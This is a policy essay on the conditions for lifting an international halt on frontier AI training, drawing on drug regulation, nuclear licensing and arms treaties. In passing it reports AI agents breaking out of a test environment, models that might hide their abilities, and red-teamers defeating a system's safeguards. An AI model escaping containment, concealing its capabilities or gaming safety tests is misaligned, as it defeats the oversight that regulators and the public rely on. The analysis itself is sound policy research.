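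Finally, the panel must be willing to act on what it learns. In the worked example, waiting is better than lifting the halt now only if the panel has at least a 55% chance of lifting it once research has shown that AI is safe. If fear of blame would stop the panel from lifting the halt even then, waiting is pointless. Someone who expects the panel to be badly biased therefore has a reason to prefer ending the halt earlier, even at some additional risk.

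### How much of the future a delay costs

Philosophers disagree enormously about how H compares with B. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), contains the best-known argument for patience. Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives, but he still argued against haste. Because galaxies last for billions of years, even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years (1% of a billion years).

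By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt that removed the risk from AI would be worthwhile if that risk was above one in 100 million. No panel could show that a powerful new technology was safer than that.

Bostrom's argument supports a very long halt but not a permanent one. He counts extinction as an existential catastrophe, along with anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Never developing the technology needed to settle other galaxies would presumably qualify. If a halt cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but added two points to the chance that humanity never developed that technology, it would be a mistake by his standard. People who accept his argument therefore have more reason than anyone else to care whether the experts would eventually lift the halt.

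In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett objects that the argument rests on four assumptions:

- Value rises in proportion to resources, so a second galaxy is worth as much as the first.
- Nothing important is lost if other people replace everyone now alive.
- A delay does not change how good the eventual civilisation would be.
- Benefits in the distant future count as much as benefits today.

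He finds none of them overwhelmingly convincing and disputes the third on factual grounds. If human values are so fragile that an AI might fail to preserve them, they might not survive thousands of years of cultural and biological change either. This objection is strong against a delay of a million years but weak against one of thirty.

For a delay of decades, the fourth assumption matters most. If people valued each year 1% less than the one before, a ten-year delay would reduce the value of the whole future by about 9.5%. Waiting to remove the risk from AI would then be worthwhile only if that risk were above 9.5%, rather than above one in 100 million. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting, as Bostrom points out, because they think something is equally good whenever it happens.

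Waiting can also increase the risk of extinction, which matters even to people who do not discount the future. Suppose safe AI would remove other threats, such as engineered pandemics, that carry a combined 0.1% chance of extinction each year. A ten-year halt would then expose humanity to a 1% chance of extinction from those threats, so it would be worthwhile only if the risk from AI was above roughly 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the two risks and was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. But both the size of the other threats and AI's ability to remove them are guesses.

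### Counting only people now alive

The comparison changes again for someone who cares mainly about people who already exist. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that such a person would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of people dying of old age before the benefits arrived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies this tradeoff and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

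In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A safe superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once is better than never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. This is the approval threshold again, with H equal to 40 years of life and B equal to 1,360. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold is 33%.

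The next model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. Rearranged, Bostrom's solution is to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the death rate before launch (0.025), m₁ is the death rate afterwards (about 0.0007), and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. At that level of risk, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die before they could benefit. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level.

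This table gives some of the best waiting times. The results in brackets are for people who value each year of life 3% less than the one before.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now (launch now) | Launch now (never) | Launch now (never) |
| 1% | Launch now (launch now) | Launch now (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
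| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

Bostrom emphasises that most of the waits are short. The bracketed figures also show that a ban lasting decades, or for ever, can be right even if only people now alive count. With 3% discounting, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the highest risk at which launching beats never launching from 97% to 44%. If the risk is above 44% and research is not lowering it, the best choice is never to launch.

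The best date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the wait.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would reach that point quickly and then pause before releasing it widely. In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and the best pause after its completion is 1.3 years. The draft treaty would instead stop training long before such a system exists. If Bostrom is right about when researchers learn most, a year of early halt would improve safety less than a year of late halt. But his plan requires people to build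 the dangerous system and contain it while they study it, and containment can fail before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Another model adds safety tests, and the best policy becomes launching sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. Bostrom writes that the value of the tests depends on whether decision-makers let the results change their decision. He worries that an international body with broad discretion might not, for reasons other than fear of blame. If its members were always healthy people with decades left to live, each new group could have its own reasons to wait, and the launch might never happen.

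The most obvious criticism is of the 97% figure, under which a policy that would almost certainly kill everyone counts as an improvement because the remaining 3% chance is of extremely long lives. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and the waits grow somewhat longer when he adjusts for this. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom says in a note at the top of the online version of his paper that choosing the best date overall would require considering other important factors, including the effect on existential risk, so the 97% is not his recommendation.

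### How far the argument about drugs carries over

Approving a useless drug and rejecting a working one usually do similar amounts of harm. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the harm from approving a useless drug ranges from a tenth of the harm from rejecting a working one, for pancreatic cancer, to slightly more than that harm, for prostate cancer. With AI, the ratio depends on whose interests we count and how far into the future we count them.

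| View of the stakes | Harm compared with benefit | Neutral threshold | Threshold with a blame ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, who could live 1,400 years; launch now or never | 0.03 times | 97% | 63% |
| People now alive, who could gain 20 years; launch now or never | 2 times | 33% | 2.4% |
| Everyone alive against 8 million deaths from delay | 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| All future generations, without discounting; ten-year delay | 100 million times | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 billion |

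If the risk is 10%, a blame ratio of 20 changes the decision only in the second row. A panel would lift the halt in the first row even if it feared blame, and would keep it in the last two even if it were neutral. The critics' case against the FDA therefore applies to AI only if the two errors are of comparable size, or if researchers can show that the risk is far below 10%.

Both conditions are in dispute. Barnett gives considerable weight to people now alive and doubts that the arguments for catastrophe are strong enough to justify an indefinite pause. He thinks such a pause would probably do more harm than good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban with no time limit, think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. If they are right, a neutral panel should keep the halt in every row of the table.

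## Expiry dates, deadlines and lifting in stages

A rule that only made a halt easier to end would be disastrous if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. But if the risk is tiny, leaving the whole decision to experts who fear blame could lead to millions of deaths. A good rule would make the decision depend more on evidence about the risk and less on who would take the blame.

### Letting a ban lapse

If a ban has an expiry date, someone has to take responsibility for renewing it. This changes the blame ratio, r, in the threshold formula. People blame officials more for what they do than for what they fail to do, so renewing a needless ban should attract more blame than leaving it in place, and letting a ban lapse should attract less blame than voting to lift it.

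Suppose acting doubles the blame for a given loss, and the blame ratio is 20 when lifting the ban takes a vote. An expiry date would halve the blame for a wrongful approval and double the blame for a wrongful delay, so the ratio would fall to 5. If the harm would be ten times the benefit, the highest probability of harm at which officials would approve would rise from 0.5% to 2%. The doubling is a guess, and the real effect may be smaller, because everyone would know the date in advance and would notice if officials let a famous ban lapse.

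American drug law once had a default of this kind. Under the 1938 Act, a company's application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, as the agency's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts. The thalidomide application arrived on 12 September 1960, so the drug could have gone on sale in November if the FDA had not intervened.

Frances Kelsey stopped the application without rejecting it. She told the company that its animal studies and human trials were incomplete, which started a new 60-day period, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* An FDA historian quoted in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) says the clock restarted several times because she kept asking for evidence. She still had not approved the drug when foreign officials linked it to birth defects, about a year after the application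 arrived.

Kelsey was right, but an official could have used the same method to hold up a good drug for just as long. An AI panel could do this too if the rules let it extend a halt whenever the evidence was incomplete, because evidence about a model that nobody has trained is always incomplete.

Renewal can also become routine. The 1992 law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it every time. Merkel's suspension of Germany's oldest reactors was meant to last three months, but they never reopened.

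One arms treaty with an expiry date has become permanent, and another has lapsed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a term of ten years and could be extended by at most five. The two countries agreed on the extension a month before the treaty would have ended. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired, as Finke notes. Neither country had concluded that the weapons were no longer dangerous. A halt on AI could likewise lapse because of a quarrel unrelated to safety.

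### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke's July 2026 paper, which introduced the term "relaxation condition", sets out an agreement that would expire after five years. NATO members and China would sign it and cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model. During the five years, the signatories would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the signatories could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

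A country could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke's main worry is that a country outside the agreement might start building data centres big enough to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would have roughly that long to respond. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice.

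Experts would have very different incentives under the two plans. If they propose nothing, the halt stays in force under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but ends under Finke's plan unless the governments extend it. The governments also have to accept the conditions, which is meant to prevent the organisation from making them too strict or too lax.

Finke found no clear precedent for writing such conditions. None of the treaties in the survey, which include those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer, specifies what must be achieved before the whole agreement can end. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

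The paper grades seven approaches on four criteria: accuracy (how well a condition tracks the real risk), verifiability (how easily everyone can tell that it has been met), sovereignty (how free countries remain to change their minds) and precedent (how well similar terms have worked before). Finke would give accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

| What would loosen or end the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
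|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

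"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. It is the only condition graded high for accuracy, but nobody knows how to write it down. A date is easy to specify but carries no information about the risk, and Finke's plan uses it mainly to make governments agree on a better condition.

The expiry date could also cause problems. Companies that expected the agreement to end could spend the last year preparing for a burst of training, and anyone with a stake in the result would know when to lobby. Finke also doesn't say whether the signatories could extend the agreement a second time. If they could extend it indefinitely, the plan would become a halt that lasts until some government objects.

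With 33 signatories (NATO's 32 members and China), an objection would be quite likely. If an extension needed unanimous consent, and each signatory had an independent 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only 72%. Finke suggests that the consent of a smaller group could be enough.

Accidental endings matter much more for an AI halt than for most bans. At a 10% risk of extinction, a 28% chance that the halt lapses by accident would lead to about 225 million expected deaths if nobody restored it. At the earlier illustrative rate of 3 million deaths a year, it would take 75 years of needless delay to cause as many. Full expiry therefore suits a ban where ending too early and ending too late do similar harm much better than it suits one that guards against extinction.

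### Deadlines for a decision

Congress replaced the 60-day default in the *Drug Amendments of 1962* but still set a time limit. The FDA had 180 days to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing, unless the company agreed to wait longer. The limit had little force, since by the end of the 1980s the average review took more than five times as long. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, describe the two decades before 1992 as having no time constraints on these reviews.

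Under the 1992 user-fee law, drug companies paid fees that the FDA could spend on reviewers, and in return the agency aimed to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. Most drugs had a deadline of twelve months, later cut to ten, and the most important ones had six. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

Reviews became much faster. According to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and estimated that they would still have fallen to 20.4 if the earlier trend had continued. By that estimate, the law accounted for about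 six of the ten months saved, and most of the gain came in the law's first five years.

The effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from the effect of the money. The FDA increased its review staff from about 1,300 to 2,300 over the same period, and that alone would have sped up reviews.

A deadline leaves the approval threshold unchanged but gives the regulator more to lose by waiting for more evidence. This is partly because a reporter can check a missed date, unlike a death caused by the lack of a drug. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine, in *Prescription for Error?*, that missing a deadline mainly hurt the FDA's reputation, since investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to complain.

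But officials can also meet a deadline by refusing. The FDA can meet its deadline by sending an application back with a list of problems. The deadline for a first decision was ten months, but GAO found that the median approval time for standard drugs with new active ingredients rose from about 13 months to 20 after 1998. A panel in charge of an AI halt could likewise meet its deadlines by turning down every request.

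#### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

In March 2008 Carpenter, the medical student Evan Zucker and the physician Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the FDA gave the drug a "black box" warning, the strongest kind, or if the drug left the market for safety reasons. In the first version of the paper, 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

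The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the agency's own records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs and 11, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

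CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the FDA's own published count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but that the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drugs, said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one if it had doubts about safety.

Carpenter and colleagues later used a larger sample of approvals, from 1993 to 2007. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. They suggest that officials in a hurry may neglect the final stages of a review, such as writing the label and planning how to manage a drug's risks. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reran the analysis with what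 they considered cleaner data and more control variables, and found that the link was neither robust nor significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had a stake in the result.

Other evidence suggests that faster reviews in general did little harm. Wang and the economist Henry Grabowski found no association between the length of a review and serious side effects from 1993 to 2003, after adjusting for how novel each drug was and other factors. GAO found that the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from 3.10% in the eight years before the law to 3.47% in the eight years after it. The rate jumped from 1.56% for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 to 5.34% for those approved from 1997 to 2000, though the FDA objected that the numbers were too small to be very meaningful.

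Approvals clearly bunched up before the deadlines. From 1993 to 2004, the FDA's chance of approving a drug during the final two months of its review period was 3.4 times the chance at other points. It is less clear that this harmed patients. The studies can be reconciled if quick reviews are usually fine but rushing to finish one sometimes causes harm, though the evidence for such harm is weak.

A rushed decision on AI would be far more dangerous than one on a drug. Carpenter and the political scientist Justin Grimmer modelled deadlines and found that doubling the penalty for lateness could increase errors fourfold or more. Carpenter would rather speed up reviews by hiring more staff, which seems better for an AI panel too. The FDA's deadlines also applied to data that companies had already collected. If an AI panel is waiting for research that nobody has done, a deadline will not produce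 it.

### Conditions fixed in advance

Governments could instead set the conditions for ending the halt before anyone applied to have it lifted. The panel would then only have to certify that developers had met them. If an AI model later caused harm, the panel's members could blame the rule. In the threshold model, governments would fix the threshold in advance, so the panel's own blame ratio would have less influence on the decision.

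This works only if the conditions leave little to judgement. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* require officials to approve a drug unless one of six grounds for refusal applies, but one ground is that the official has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe", and a cautious reviewer can nearly always want more. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, leave at least as much to judgement.

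Precise conditions have the opposite weakness, because companies can aim at the test instead of safety. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content in ten test cases. They often succeeded in individual cases, but none succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A condition that no tester succeed in all ten cases would have been met in the first round but not in the second.

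Suppose that, in the earlier example of repeated tests, an agreement required the panel to lift the halt after six passes. If a dangerous model passed each test half the time, six passes would bring the risk down to 1.5%. If companies trained their models on similar tests until a dangerous one passed nine times in ten, six passes would leave the risk at 35%, and the panel would still have to lift the halt.

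Lifland and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private, which would make cheating harder. But opponents of AI can cheat too. Finke points out that if lifting the halt required a period without AI-related incidents, someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident.

Governments could also set conditions that developers can't meet. Finke discusses a proposal that developers should prove mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements, but notes that many people in AI treat such proofs as intractable. A government that wanted a permanent halt could require these proofs without admitting its aim. Even well-meaning drafters would have reason to be strict, since they might be blamed for a condition that turned out to be too easy to meet. Fixing conditions in advance therefore moves the fear of blame from the panel to the drafting committee. That may still help, because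 the drafters would not be approving a particular model.

### Raising the limit in steps

A halt can be lifted in stages. Finke envisages a series of gradual increases in the training limit. Ten doublings would raise the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations to about 10^27. At one doubling a year, that would take a decade, and the experts could stop at any point.

Smaller steps do less harm if something goes wrong, but this alone would not make a panel more willing to take them, because B / (B + rH) stays the same if a step has a tenth of both the benefit and the possible harm. Steps help when each one is less likely to cause harm than lifting the whole halt, when they produce evidence about the next step, or when officials can reverse them before most of the harm occurs.

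Reversal has a large effect on the threshold. The table assumes the harm would be ten times the benefit if nobody reversed the step.

| Share of the harm that reversal would prevent | Neutral threshold | Threshold with a blame ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| Half | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 50% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 91% | 33% |

If officials could reliably undo 90% of the harm, a panel with a blame ratio of 20 would accept nearly ten times as much risk as before.

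Small steps can also add up to a risk that the panel would never have accepted all at once. Suppose it would accept a 0.5% risk for the full benefits of lifting the halt. If a step brought only a tenth of those benefits but could cause just as much harm, the panel should accept a risk of only about 0.05%. If it instead accepted 0.4% at each of ten steps, the total risk would be 3.9%.

#### Provisional approval of drugs

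The FDA has had a form of staged approval since 1992, when it created accelerated approval, the route it later used for aducanumab. A company can start selling a drug for a serious condition based on indirect evidence of benefit, but according to ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), it must then run further trials to confirm that the drug helps patients. If the trials fail to confirm this, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

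Accelerated approval brought some excellent drugs to patients early. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* cites pembrolizumab, which transformed the treatment of advanced melanoma.

The second stage has gone less well. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. At the end of that period, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Four were between five and twelve years late. Many of the other unfinished trials were not due yet.

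*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Companies had confirmed a benefit for 51 and withdrawn 16, and 23 were still awaiting a final result. About a quarter of those with a final result had failed. Only 27 of the 90 had evidence that patients lived longer, which suggests that the standard for confirming a benefit was sometimes low.

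Withdrawal was also slow. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* looked at 23 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved based on trials without a comparison group and that were later withdrawn. They stayed on the market for five years on average, and one stayed for ten.

A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry with a trial that could take the drug off the market. Consistent with this, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among 102 uses that eventually won full approval, the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest, so a late trial is a warning sign. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Congress has since given the FDA more power to make companies start the confirmatory trial before approval, and companies must now report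 progress every six months.

Under an AI halt, companies that had used a higher limit to train a profitable model would have the same reason to delay any study that might justify lowering it. Governments could give each increase its own expiry date, so that the limit would fall back unless the safety research was finished on time. That would make the first approval easier for a panel that fears blame. The panel would still have to act to make the increase permanent, but by then it would have more evidence.

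#### Whether an AI step can be reversed

When a company withdraws a drug, patients stop taking it and most of the harm ends. Lowering a training limit would prevent new models but would not remove the ones companies had already trained. Whether officials could reverse a step in lifting the ban would therefore depend on what had happened to those models.

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. But a trained model is a file of numbers, and a thief who copies the file can run it elsewhere. If the developer has published the file, nobody can recall it. Even if the file is never stolen or published, other companies can copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Lifland and colleagues expect that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly for this reason. Researchers would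 also remember the methods they had used.

A step is therefore most reversible if the rules require developers to keep each new model in a monitored facility, limit who can use it, and publish nothing about how they made it. Those rules would also postpone most of the benefit, and developers might not follow them. While the FDA was considering thalidomide, the drug's American distributor gave it to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge, and the FDA later identified 17 American children with birth defects linked to it.

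Reversal also depends on early warning. If models became more dangerous gradually, the panel could cancel the fourth doubling after a bad result from the third. If a model hid its abilities, or if one doubling crossed a critical point, the first sign of trouble might come too late. Steps therefore protect well against harms that build up slowly, such as fraud or job losses, but much less well against a sudden loss of control. The table's bottom rows do not apply to extinction, because nobody can reverse it.

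The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make the limit easier to lower than to raise. This would make the halt harder to lift, but it would also make a small increase safer to try, because the Director-General alone could cancel it at once.

Steps could also take effect without a vote. Lifland and colleagues propose, as one option for the United States, letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Each model would become available for that work when its waiting period ended, unless officials acted to stop it. This has the main advantage of an expiry date without the danger of ending every restriction on one day. But the model would exist during the wait, so someone could still steal it, and the wait would be useful only if researchers spent it looking for problems.

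## Changing what the experts are rewarded and blamed for

Experts who fear blame can keep asking for more evidence even when a ban has an expiry date or a schedule of steps. Governments could also keep the same rules but change what experts stand to gain or lose by applying them.

### A duty to weigh both errors

A safety regulator usually has a legal duty to prevent harm but no duty to avoid needless delay, so its officials can ignore the benefits lost to delay without breaking any rule. If legislators require them to weigh those benefits, officials who approve something can say they were applying the law, and critics can cite the same law when they challenge a refusal.

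The United States is trying this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. In a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, President Trump accused the commission of guarding against "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the downsides of doing so. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but the NRC has authorised far fewer since then, and only two of those have entered commercial operation.

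The figures are weaker evidence than they look. If only two of the newly authorised reactors have ever operated, companies must have abandoned, postponed or not yet finished the others after the NRC approved them. Trump also complained that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, a practice that would reward slow reviews even if nobody at the commission feared blame.

Congress had already told the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to add to its mission that regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. According to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, the old statement mentioned only protecting the public, the environment and national security, whereas the new one is about "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025) describes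 the guidance that followed, which says that staff should consider what can go right as well as what can go wrong, and that managers should expect and accept mistakes. The commission also planned new performance indicators, many of them about timeliness.

The law kept the safety standard at "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". In comments the NRC published, one commissioner compared this standard to the strike zone in baseball. An umpire has to call a strike for any pitch inside the zone, and the NRC should likewise be ready to find a reactor safe once it has reasonable assurance, "no more and no less". On this reading, staff check whether the danger is below a fixed level and do not weigh benefit against harm. The new mission is meant to stop them from asking for more safety than the standard requires.

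Trump's order went much further. It requires a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on keeping an old one running. The deadlines can be paused only if the applicant is at fault. To enforce them, the order caps the hourly fees that the NRC can recover, so a late review costs the commission money.

Reviews have become faster. On 9 November 2026, the NRC allowed the construction of four small reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas, after a review that took 18 months according to Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026). It was the third construction permit for an advanced reactor this year (NRC, 2026) and the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled design in nearly 60 years (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). The commission has also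 set schedules for hearings where opponents contest a licence. Most of these hearings should now take about a year instead of the several years they often took before, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

It is hard to attribute any of this to the duty to weigh both errors, because the duty arrived alongside deadlines, fee caps and a president demanding results. Demand for electricity has also risen sharply, which the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, gave as a reason for regulators to act more quickly (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). It is also too early to tell whether the approvals were right. The Texas permit covers only construction, and the owner needs a separate licence before loading fuel.

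Lyman (2026) argues in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors* that the NRC met its deadline by postponing the hardest question. The Texas design has no physical containment structure and relies on the fuel to hold in radioactive material during a severe accident. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says nobody has shown that the fuel would do this, and that the NRC should have settled the question before allowing construction. By the time the commission returns to it, the owner will have spent heavily on the reactors, and Trump's order tells the NRC to limit the circumstances in which it can demand design changes during construction. Both could make the second licence much harder to refuse than the first.

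The order also shows how a duty to weigh both errors can turn into pressure to find less danger. The NRC assumes that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small. Trump said this model lacks a sound scientific basis and told the commission to reconsider it. In the threshold formula, halving the estimate of harm has the same effect on a decision as halving the blame ratio. An official under pressure to approve can therefore appear to weigh both errors fairly while choosing an estimate of harm low enough to justify approval.

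The NRC is also doing this work with fewer people. GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement.

Governments could give a resumption body the same duty without the deadlines. Its founding agreement could say that the halt must last no longer than safety requires, and make the experts publish a yearly comparison of the two errors. This duty would matter only if somebody enforced it. Trump's order states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so the president, not a judge, would have to discipline NRC officials who ignore it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would have to discipline the experts.

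### Publishing the cost of delay

That yearly comparison would need a figure for the harm caused by delay. Critics can quote a number in a headline even if they cannot name a victim, as the *Wall Street Journal* did in 1981 with "100,000 Killed".

A regulator's past decisions also reveal how it weighs the two errors. Montazerhodjat and Lo make this calculation by working backwards from the FDA's standard of evidence, and the threshold formula can be turned round in the same way. If p is the probability of harm at which an agency is just willing to approve, its blame ratio is

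r = B × (1 − p) / (p × H)

Suppose an agency approves a product with a 2% chance of harm but refuses a similar one with a 3% chance. If the harm would be ten times the benefit, the agency's ratio is between 3.2 and 4.9. If the harm would be only five times the benefit, the ratio is between 6.5 and 9.8.

The method is therefore only as good as its estimates. Montazerhodjat and Lo's best false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer trials rises from 27.9% to 51.2% if they assume that 60% of the drugs work instead of 50%. They suggest that the FDA create an advisory board of patient groups to assign explicit weights to the harm from both errors. Doctors, drug executives and regulators could also join, but the board would only advise, so that none of them could use it to control the decision.

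The FDA has taken a small step in this direction. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, in which researchers start with an estimate of how likely a drug is to work and revise it as results arrive. According to Witold, a contributor to Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, the draft lets companies and the agency agree to drop the usual limit on false positives and instead consider the consequences of "approving an ineffective drug or of not approving an effective drug". Witold welcomed this but pointed out that the draft covers it in one very general paragraph, and the guidance is not binding. A reader added that companies and the FDA would have to agree on the values, and that the agency would have to keep them consistent as reviewers changed.

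An AI halt would reveal much less about how its experts weigh the two errors, because they might always refuse to lift it. Suppose lifting the halt too early would be a thousand times as harmful as keeping it needlessly, and the experts refuse at a 1% risk. The formula shows only that their blame ratio is above 0.1, so even experts who feared wrongful delay nine times as much as wrongful approval would refuse.

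A direct estimate would also be very uncertain. If better models prevented 1 death in 200 instead of 1 in 20, the earlier figure of 3 million needless deaths a year would fall to 300,000, and a neutral panel would lift the halt only if the risk were at most about 0.01%, instead of about 0.1%.

AI companies would have a reason to exaggerate the harm from delay, and a cautious panel would have a reason to understate it. A separate body with expertise in health statistics would be more credible, especially if it started work before a halt began. It could record what companies predicted for each new model, such as the number of new treatments within three years, and check what happened. If the predictions had usually been five times too high, it could divide later ones by five. The same body, or a similar one, should publish the risk of lifting the halt alongside the harm from keeping it. Otherwise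 the yearly report would embarrass only the experts who refused to lift the halt.

### An advocate for lifting the halt

Governments could appoint someone to attend hearings and appeal decisions on behalf of those who lose from delay, which a report cannot do. Many American states have a similar official who argues for households when electricity companies ask to raise prices.

Carpenter's measure of political demand gives no weight to patients without lobbyists, even if there are a million of them. An advocate with a salary and a staff would give them some political weight. Under an AI halt, such an advocate could have the right to see the experts' evidence, publish a dissent and get a written answer. The advocate could also propose exemptions or safety tests that nobody else had an interest in requesting.

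For centuries the Catholic Church did a version of the reverse, appointing an official known as the devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II greatly reduced the role in 1983, and he went on to canonise 482 people, more than all the popes of the previous four centuries combined. But he had also halved the number of miracles required and clearly wanted more saints, so weakening the role may explain little of the increase.

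The main objection is that companies with trillions of dollars at stake would already be powerful advocates for lifting an AI halt, and would not need a public official's help. The advocate should therefore represent patients and other people outside the industry, and should be barred from working for an AI company afterwards.

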